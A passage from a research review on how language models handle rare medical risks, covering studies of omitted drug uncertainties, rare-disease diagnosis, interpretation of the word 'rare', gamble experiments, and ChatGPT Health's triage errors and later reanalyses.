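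A more direct question recovered much less in a study of new cancer drugs. *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers the ten cancer drugs approved by the FDA between 2019 and 2022 on which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent the most. The FDA's reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the trials behind these approvals. For nine of the ten drugs, the reviewers doubted how well the results would apply to other patients. Some trials also had no comparison group.

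The researchers first asked four models how well each drug works for its condition. GPT-4 mentioned four of the 38 uncertainties, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 mentioned three each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned two. When the researchers asked whether anything was uncertain about how well the drug works, each model mentioned five to eight (13 to 21%).

If the models could retrieve these doubts and had merely left them out, their answers to the second question should have included more of them. The models more likely had not encoded the doubts or could not retrieve them. The drugs are well known, but the doubts are recorded in regulatory reviews and probably repeated in few other texts. In that respect, the doubts resemble the contraindications that Rayeed and colleagues studied.

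Most of the models gave nearly the same general uncertainties for every drug. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers, so preference tuning could encourage such responses. But Cherla and colleagues did not compare models before and after tuning.

All four models are old, and newer ones that search the web might find the reviews. The researchers also did not judge which uncertainties were decision-critical. For example, a trial without a comparison group may not show whether a drug prolongs life. That could change the decision of a patient who has another treatment, but a patient with no alternative might take the drug anyway.

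### Omissions from specialist advice

A test of decision-critical omissions has to grade how much harm each omission could cause. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one from written questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The latest version, from 2026, has 100 cases in ten specialties, along with 1,000 variants that change details without changing the right advice. The researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions for these cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). Harm counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

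Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose good advice for a patient consists of seven actions. Omitting any of the first six would do mild harm, and omitting the seventh would do severe harm. An answer that contains only the first six has an ordinary recall of 6/7, or 86%, but a weighted recall of 6/(6 + 24), or 20%.

Under these weights, if missing a danger is a severe error and an unnecessary precaution is a mild one, the missed danger counts 24 times as much, which puts the action threshold at 1/25, or 4%. However, Wu and colleagues chose the lowest weights at which small changes made little difference to the ranking of models. They did not base them on how much worse one harm is than another.

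The main comparison covered 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools did best. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

That result would support the idea that models underweight rare evidence only if the omitted actions concerned rare dangers, and the researchers did not grade rarity. Their report suggests that many of the omitted actions were ordinary. They say many involved counselling and follow-up, which both models and doctors may not see as part of answering the question. Their simplified example is a urinary infection, for which good advice includes familiar steps such as a urine test, a standard antibiotic and an explanation of when to come back.

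Some of the ordinary items may protect against rare dangers. Doctors tell patients when to come back partly because an infection occasionally spreads to the kidneys or the blood. A model that omits this advice leaves out the patient's main protection against an unlikely complication, even though the advice is very common in text. Comparing how often models omit actions that address common and rare dangers of equal severity would show whether rarity makes omission more likely.

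Strict grading also inflates the number of omissions. The language model that Wu and colleagues used as a grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so the problem is mainly the demanding standard, which is suited to a reader who does only what the answer explicitly says.

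Telling the general models to be complete improved their scores, so some of their omissions came from answering briefly rather than from a lack of knowledge. The same instructions made the clinical tools slightly worse, perhaps because their developers had already tuned the built-in instructions. Having another model review the answer could also help if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies scored 2.6 points higher than models that reviewed their own work, which suggests that different models miss different things.

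Physicians can also leave out important advice that a model gives them. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often omitted the model's appropriate recommendations. Their plans also contained appropriate actions that the model had missed. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's.

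### Diagnosing rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how well models diagnose diseases that are rare in the world. They gave each system a list of a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five most likely diseases. The small models did far worse on the rarest (ultra-rare) diseases than on the less rare ones, but the gap was much smaller for larger models.

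| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The benefit of thinking looks larger than it is because, with thinking on, DeepSeek failed to return an answer for some of the harder ultra-rare cases. On the cases it answered both with and without thinking, the gain was only 1.9 points.

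A few well-known diseases account for much of the high accuracy on less rare cases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone makes up 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection. When the researchers counted each disease once instead of each patient, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. The drop in accuracy from less rare to ultra-rare diseases was 9- to 25-fold counting by patient and 2- to 6-fold counting by disease. Accuracy declines by either measure, but the larger figures partly reflect high accuracy on a few well-known diseases.

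Ranking a rarer disease lower is also sometimes correct. Suppose disease A affects one person in 100,000 and disease B one in a million, and a patient's findings are five times as likely with B as with A. By Bayes' theorem, A is still twice as probable, so a careful doctor would put A first and keep B on the list. A test that includes many patients with B would count this ranking as an error for each of them. The matching program ignores how common each disease is, which may partly explain why its accuracy falls so little. Its result is also uncertain because the same people often compiled both the patient records and the disease profiles. Under a stricter control for this overlap, its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 5.2%.

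A model that is seldom right can't solve the problem by answering only when it is confident. If it is right in a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on those it answers cannot exceed p/c. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so if it answered one case in ten, at most 46% of its answers could be correct, and only if it answered every case it had got right. The small models stayed badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases, so a doctor could not have relied on their stated confidence as a warning.

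### Prevalence and frequency in text

Jiang and colleagues wanted to separate a disease's prevalence from how often it appears in text, but they could not inspect the models' training data. As a substitute, they used the number of patients with each disease in their own collection, assuming that this number reflects how much doctors have published about the disease.

The accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases was 15.9 percentage points when each disease counted once. It fell to 15.1 points when only diseases with the same number of patients in the collection were compared. A second analysis paired each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one that had a similar number of patients, and found a gap of 16.9 points. But there were only 13 pairs, and the number of patients in one database is a poor measure of how often a disease appears in the trillions of words a model is trained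 on.

Jiang and colleagues also report a conflicting result from RareArena, another rare-disease benchmark. Its developers found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, and they attributed the differences in accuracy between diseases to how often PubMed papers mention them. All of RareArena's cases come from published reports, so a disease with very few patients can still have many papers about it. This makes RareArena better for measuring the effect of text but worse for measuring the effect of prevalence.

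How often a disease appears in text seems more likely than its prevalence to explain poor recall, because accuracy in the closed-book experiments rose with the number of relevant documents. Prevalence might still affect how a model ranks the diseases it does recall. Neither study separates the two effects.

### Rare diseases in hospital records

Published cases usually present a short list of relevant findings, whereas a hospital record mixes them with everything else that happened to the patient. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 hospital patients. A language model found possible mentions, and four medical students checked them. For 145 patients, at least three students agreed that a rare disease was present. These patients averaged about 128 recorded findings each, many times more than patients in earlier benchmarks.

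The researchers gave five open models the findings and asked each for the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best, ranking the right disease first in 20% of cases and in the top ten in 40%. OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama trained further on medical text, ranked it first in 9% and in the top ten in 26%.

The models' preference for common diseases can't explain these failures, because the prompt asked only for rare ones. The models either did not recall the disease or could not pick out the findings that pointed to it. Eiz AlDin and colleagues favour the second explanation because the patients usually had at least one finding from the standard description of their disease. That is weak evidence when a patient has 128 findings and a single finding can be associated with more than 1,000 diseases. The patients whose diseases the models missed also matched the standard descriptions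 less well, so their cases were probably harder.

The researchers didn't include common diseases for comparison, so the results can't show how much worse the models do on rare ones. Some of the diseases may also have had little to do with why the patient was in hospital, which would make them hard for anyone to guess from the findings. The researchers tested no leading commercial models, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest larger models would do better.

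### Very hard published cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a Microsoft system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which doctors find especially hard, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) had reported up to 85% for an earlier version of the system on *New England Journal* cases.

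The system, called MAI-DxO, makes one language model play five doctors. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site DoNews, the first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as evidence arrives. The second chooses tests that could distinguish between those diseases. The third, a "challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the reasoning for consistency.

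One case shows how this can help find a rare diagnosis. A patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO took into account that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit. It identified scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, as a possible cause and confirmed it with a blood test.

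GPT-5 had surely learned about scurvy, which is rare in rich countries but very common in text. It failed because it settled on an explanation for the weak legs and did not look for one that also covered the gums and teeth. In other cases the researchers reviewed, GPT-5 or the older model o3 also stuck with its first explanation. A model can therefore neglect decisive evidence about a condition it has learned well, and changing how it works through a case can sometimes prevent this.

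The results count against the claim that AI systems are generally poor at rare diagnoses. But journals publish such cases because they are unusual, so a system that favours surprising answers has an advantage. In an ordinary clinic, where many people have similar symptoms but nothing rare, the same tendency could lead to needless tests. Accuracy on difficult cases doesn't measure how often that would happen. The emergency cases address part of this concern because they are more typical. Naming the right disease is also a different task from deciding how urgently someone needs care.

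### How models interpret the word "rare"

Models can also make a rare risk sound too likely. Drug leaflets often use a single word to describe how often a side effect occurs, and a patient may ask a chatbot what the word means. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet such questions and compared the answers with the European Commission's guidance for drug labels and with earlier research on how people understand the same words.

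| Word | European guidance | Average of the four models | Average of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |

The models overstated the official risk for all three words, most so for "rare", where their average was 42 times the top of the official range. They were still closer to the guidance than people were. The figures for people come from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review that found wide variation both between and within studies.

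These errors could change a decision. Suppose a serious side effect would do about 50 times as much harm as stopping the drug, so a patient should stop if the chance of the side effect is above 2%. A side effect that the label calls rare has a probability of at most 0.1%, so the patient should continue. If a chatbot says that "rare" means about 4%, the patient may stop taking a drug that was worth the risk.

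The models may have learned how people ordinarily use "rare", which is reasonable in everyday conversation, but official usage is much narrower. Vanderbilt Health notes that a disease counts as rare in the United States if fewer than 200,000 people have it. That is less than about 0.06% of the population, which is also below the limit for a rare side effect.

The figures in the table come from prompts that told the models to give a number. Without that instruction, GPT-4o and Gemini gave no number about 93% of the time, Grok 76% and Claude 31%. The odds of getting no number were 3.25 times as high when the question concerned a severe condition and 4.63 times as high when the patient sounded anxious. Earlier research has found that patients prefer numbers. The four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may answer differently.

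Numbers help people judge these risks. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on drug leaflets, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 2.1%. A chatbot that quotes the frequency from the drug's label would not have to interpret the word "rare."

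## Experiments on decisions with rare outcomes and emergencies

Models trained to reason step by step mostly choose the better gamble when given the odds, but models do worse when inferring the odds from past results. In medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), the best-known test found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies, though most of those misses came from a single asthma case. Later studies suggest that the underlying models can usually identify patients in danger, and that their default level of caution and the format of their answers explain much of the failure.

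### Described and experienced risks

People treat a rare outcome differently depending on how they learn about it. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in prospect theory that people who read the odds of a gamble give small probabilities too much weight. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported that people who learn the odds by trying the options choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

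A gamble from Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, shows how this can change a decision. Option A always pays nothing. Option B wins 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points the other 10%. The expected value of B is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

A is therefore better by an average of a tenth of a point per round. If a player treats the chance of the loss as w instead of 10%, B seems to be worth (1 − w) − 10w, or 1 − 11w, which is above zero whenever w is less than 1/11, or about 9.1%. (This is also the action threshold for a cost ratio of 10.) Treating the 10% chance as 9% is enough to make B look better than A.

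Prospect theory predicts that someone who reads these odds will overweight the loss and choose A. But people who play repeatedly see B win nine times out of ten and tend to choose B.

### Learning from repeated choices

Horowitz and Plonsky gave this gamble and three others to 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player faced one gamble for 100 rounds. The instructions did not give the odds, but after every round the player saw the outcomes of both options. In a second gamble, B loses 1 point 90% of the time and wins 10 points 10% of the time, so B is better by a tenth of a point on average.

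Some copies of each model played in an ordinary running conversation, and others received a full list of past results in every prompt. The table shows how often each group chose B.

| Player | Rare loss (A is better) | Rare win (B is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
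| People | 71% | 28% |

Every group chose the worse option more often than the better one, which is consistent with underweighting the rare outcome. Most of the models' results were more extreme than the people's.

The models seem to have made this mistake because they relied on the latest round. A player who always picks whichever option did better last time would choose B in about 90% of rounds of the rare-loss gamble, because B does better that often. GPT-4o mini with the full list chose B 90% of the time, and 98% of its choices fitted this rule, compared with 67% of people's. Right after a large loss, the models nearly all avoided B, but one round later they mostly behaved as if the loss had never happened. People reacted least to a rare outcome three rounds after it, and then became more wary again.

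The models briefly overreacted to rare outcomes and then neglected them, even with every past result in the prompt. But the experiment is a weak test of whether models neglect evidence that matters, because the wrong choice loses only a tenth of a point per round. Both models are also small and old.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used three pairs of gambles to test whether 20 models and 360 people choose differently when they are told the odds than when they see past payoffs. Neither the models nor the people played repeated rounds. In one condition, the prompt stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. In the other, it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs, and the model had to work out the odds itself.

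The researchers correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff, so a score of 1 would be a perfect match. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the expected payoff.

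When lists of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, every leading model chose less like the ideal player. The change was fairly small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People chose somewhat better from the lists than from the stated odds.

Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning affects choices between gambles, and that other parts of training make little difference. A version of Qwen2.5 7B with extra training in mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version behaved like the conversational ones. This is some evidence against preference tuning as the main cause of poor choices between gambles, but it may not apply to medical questions, which usually aren't maths problems.

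A low correlation doesn't show whether a model gave rare outcomes too little weight or too much. It can also be reasonable for a model to choose differently when it reads a list of sampled outcomes. An outcome with a 5% chance will be missing from 20 random draws about 36% of the time, and a model that reads a list without that outcome has no reason to expect it.

Stories may also affect models in ways that numbers alone don't. Ge and colleagues found that describing a gamble in terms of gains or losses hardly affected reasoning models. But *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found large effects when the gambles were presented as stories, even in the reasoning model o3. In one story, a coach chooses tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game, and every option has the same expected value. Across five models, the riskiest tactic accounted for 0.8% of choices when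 the game was tied and 85.6% when the coach's team was behind. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form. A team that is 15 points down has good reason to gamble, so the models may not have been wrong. Still, a model that chooses well between numerical gambles may not choose well about patients, who describe symptoms rather than probabilities.

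### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. Testing began on 9 January 2026, two days after ChatGPT Health launched. The descriptions covered 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers ran each description under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, an obstacle to getting care, and a remark that made the problem sound more or less serious. This produced 960 answers.

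Each answer had to contain a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to decide the right letter for each description. For half of the descriptions they accepted either of two neighbouring letters, and the table covers only the other half.

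| Right answer | Descriptions | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in a few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor in 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The same tool rated mild problems as too urgent and emergencies as not urgent enough. Many of the false alarms would do little harm, since they only recommended an unnecessary appointment. The tool did respond to reassuring evidence. It gave an over-urgent answer to 95.3% of the mildest cases when it had only symptoms and history, but to 34.4% when it had test results or other findings. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room. The published figures contradict this, because 35 of the 160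 answers to C cases were too urgent, and the only answer more urgent than C is D, the emergency room.

The emergency figure is based on only 64 answers, far fewer than 960. They come from four descriptions covering just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers pointed to four textbook emergencies they had tested separately later in January: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction, and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery.

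| Emergency | Missed with test results or other findings | Missed with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions, the tool missed 33 of 192 emergencies (17%), and 28 of those misses were asthma cases. The 17% figure is less precise than it looks. One reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper pointed out that changing details such as race and gender barely affected the answers, so 16 answers to one description are closer to one test repeated 16 times than to 16 different tests.

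Rarity alone doesn't explain these results. A torn aorta is far rarer than a bad asthma attack, yet the tool caught every torn aorta. Another reviewer proposed that training data contain too few cases at the clinical extremes, and the researchers accepted this as a possible cause but did not test it. If rarity in text explains the errors, the rare cases would have to be emergencies that are still developing, since medical writing describes the classic ones very often. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, made a similar distinction in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but struggled when it had to judge how long a patient could wait.

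### Dangers that the answers mentioned

Some answers described the danger correctly and still advised the patient to wait. The asthma patient has wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. A blood test shows slightly raised carbon dioxide. Together with low oxygen and weak breathing, this suggests that the lungs are starting to fail. One answer called the raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case, an answer identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and gave the same advice, although guidelines treat even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency.

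In these answers the model recalled the relevant fact and wrote it down, but failed to change its recommendation in response to the warning. The researchers published examples but did not count how many of the 33 misses followed this pattern. In the ketoacidosis case, however, all five misses occurred when the tool had blood results, and several of its explanations cited the normal results as reassuring. The extra information seems to have made the decision worse by giving the model more reasons to wait.

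Weak evidence could also change the recommendation. In cases where two letters were acceptable, 13.3% of answers shifted with the remark about the problem's seriousness, compared with 3.3% without it. Slightly more than half of all the shifts in these cases were towards less urgent care. The remark had no clear effect on cases with a single right answer.

The researchers also checked when the tool displayed a banner offering help from a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought of a specific method of suicide, the banner appeared all 16 times when the description omitted test results and never when it included them. This pattern, which looks like irrelevant results hiding a critical fact, did not generalise. In another of the seven scenarios the banner appeared more often with test results, and in four it never appeared. A separate filter may control the banner, in which case it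 is a poor measure of how the model weighs evidence.

Users could not have relied on the tool's confidence to spot its mistakes. Its confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared answers to the same description. Other chatbots showed the same weakness in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where they missed 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

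### How to recover a cost ratio from a model's answers

A model that misses an emergency may have underestimated the danger, or it may have set too high a threshold for acting on it. Yamin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by reanalysing the same cases with six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked the models for the probability of an emergency and, in separate conversations, for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.

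Together the two sets of answers reveal a threshold. Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and sends only the last three to hospital. Its threshold t lies somewhere between 15% and 30%. Rearranging the formula for the action threshold gives the cost ratio:

R = (1 − t)/t

The model therefore behaves as if a missed emergency were between 2.3 and 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A model may send one patient home at a stated probability of 40% and another to hospital at 25%, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of a referral at each stated probability. The threshold is the stated probability at which the chance of a referral is 50%. Depending on the model and prompt, a single threshold generally accounted for 80 to 100% of the decisions.

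The method compares a model's decisions only with its own probability estimates, so it works without knowing which patients were really ill. This is also its main weakness, because the estimates can be wrong. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of an emergency whenever the true chance is 50%. If it refers patients when its estimate is 10% or higher, its recovered cost ratio is 9, which looks cautious. But it is referring patients only once the true risk reaches 50%, as if the two errors were equally bad. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often patients needed emergency care. A recovered ratio is therefore better evidence of how a model turns its own estimates into decisions than of how cautious it is in practice.

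### Good rankings and different defaults

A model can rank patients correctly even if every probability it gives is too high or too low. Yamin and colleagues measured ranking with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in the main comparison, so they were very good at telling which patients were in more danger.

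This comparison was fairly easy because it used only the 64 emergency prompts, which come from four descriptions, and left out 384 prompts where the physicians had accepted either C or D. When the researchers counted those borderline cases as emergencies and added the textbook cases, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. These scores are still good, so a general lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain why half of the emergencies were missed.

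The models differed much more in what they recommended. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. With no instructions about priorities, the other models in the main comparison caught 94 to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, and on how common emergencies are. Emergencies made up 11% of the cases in this test, but the share among people who consult a chatbot may be much lower. The table shows how many times worse a missed emergency must be than a false alarm for the more cautious model to beat ChatGPT Health, calculated from the two ends of the reported ranges.

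| More cautious model | If 11% of cases are emergencies | If 1% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 100%, 12% false alarms | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Catches 94%, 28% false alarms | 3.2 | 39 |

In the test, even the less accurate of these imaginary models comes out ahead if a missed emergency is at least about three times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, and few people would put the ratio that low. When only 1% of cases are emergencies, the ratio must be at least 39 for the same model to come out ahead, which is above the 10 to 25 that Dutch family doctors most often accepted for chest pain. A chatbot tuned to look safe on a test full of emergencies could therefore send too many ordinary users to hospital.

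### What happened when the prompt stated the costs

If a model recognises danger but has the wrong priorities, telling it the right ones should help. Yamin and colleagues added a penalty for each error to the prompt, for example 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and asked the model to minimise the expected penalty. They tried seven ratios, from 100 to 1 in favour of catching emergencies to 100 to 1 in favour of avoiding unnecessary visits.

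The main model tested was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. With a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set with the borderline cases, the share rose by roughly 30% and unnecessary referrals increased slightly. Across all the models, stated costs could raise the share of emergencies caught to about 100%, but with more false alarms.

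Some models followed the instructions much more closely than others. The researchers recovered a cost ratio from each new set of decisions and compared it with the one in the prompt. GPT-5.4 matched the requested ratio over most of the range even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's models did so with reasoning on. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the requested ratio was extreme. Stating the threshold itself, such as 9% for a ratio of 10, worked about as well as stating the costs.

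A hospital could also apply the threshold outside the model. Its doctors would review a sample of local cases and decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Software would then find the cut-off in the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest weighted total of these errors on the sample. If the model's probabilities are consistently too low, the best cut-off will be low too. This works as long as the model keeps ranking patients well and the relationship between its probabilities and real outcomes stays stable.

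These results suggest that much of the problem lies in the default level of caution, though they don't show where that default came from. Preference tuning or the product's hidden instructions could have set it, but Yamin and colleagues did not compare models before and after tuning.

The default also doesn't explain the whole gap. If ChatGPT Health had only applied too high a threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities, it would have caught as many emergencies as those probabilities allow at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught fewer, so it may not have applied any consistent threshold. The gap was smaller in the larger set of cases.

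When the prompt gave no costs, all the models, including GPT-5-mini, leaned towards safety relative to their own probabilities, whereas ChatGPT Health's record looks like that of a system that avoids unnecessary referrals. Probabilities that are too low could explain this mismatch, as could differences between the model and the product. The researchers could not reproduce the product because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions or settings. ChatGPT Health could also choose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", while the models in the reanalysis had to answer yes or no. Removing the middle option may by itself have changed some of the decisions.

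### Replies from OpenAI and other researchers

OpenAI objected to the design of the original study. Spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that it did not reflect how people normally talk to ChatGPT about health and gave a misleading picture of real use. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also said follow-up questions in real conversations can change the assessment of risk. The study's prompt required the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

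Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one version of each of the 60 descriptions, without the added remarks or obstacles. The prompts used either the original wording or words a patient might use to give the same facts. The models either had to answer with a letter or could answer freely, in which case two language models converted the answer to a letter. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergency descriptions counted as not urgent enough.

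| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | 20.8% | 50.0% |

With the original prompt, the six models missed 17% of the emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed one of these four versions, so the fair comparison is 25%. The six models' miss rate tripled when the wording was more natural and they could answer freely, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest.

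But the free answers in that condition were better than their scores. Every answer counted as a miss received a C, and the researchers found that these answers told the patient to get care the same day. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis patient named the condition, told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and advised going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to check. The scale has no letter for such advice, so the language models that scored it chose C. When the same message asked for a single letter, the tested models answered D every time.

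Such a plan seems to handle a rare danger well because it names the danger and specifies the finding that should change the decision. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers rated 20 as safe, but this is one person's opinion of a small sample. The plan also protects only patients who read the whole answer and can follow the plan.

The same physician did not think that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, and that case accounted for most of the original misses. If either C or D were acceptable for it, ChatGPT Health would have missed 5 of the 32 remaining emergency answers, or 16%. However, the three physicians in the original study, who worked from published guidelines and agreed closely with one another overall, classified the case as an emergency.

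The effect of format is also hard to predict. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite. Because the models write a new answer for each format, the results can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how that advice is scored.

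### When the patient leaves out the warning sign

Follow-up questions help only if the model asks the right ones. In the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free-form answers asked the patient something, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that models often fail to ask the right questions. In their example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the model never asks how quickly the pain came on.

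They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The model recognised that it could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when the patient's account was complete, and in only 13.8% when the account was 20% complete. They also cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the full description, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem themselves. People who used the models did no better than people who did not. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but the study is a reason to doubt that real conversations are safer than tests.

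Sivanathan and colleagues blame training, arguing that neither pretraining nor preference tuning teaches a model that missing a catastrophe is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. They did not test this by changing how a model was trained. The results of Yamin and colleagues count against the strongest form of the argument, since capable models do take into account that one error is worse than another when told so in the prompt. Such a prompt can't help, however, when the patient never mentions a symptom.

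OpenAI has since changed the models behind its health answers, and reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. A fair test of those improvements would use emergencies that are still developing, in which the patient mentions the decisive symptom only if the model asks.

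## How drug-safety monitoring finds weak signals

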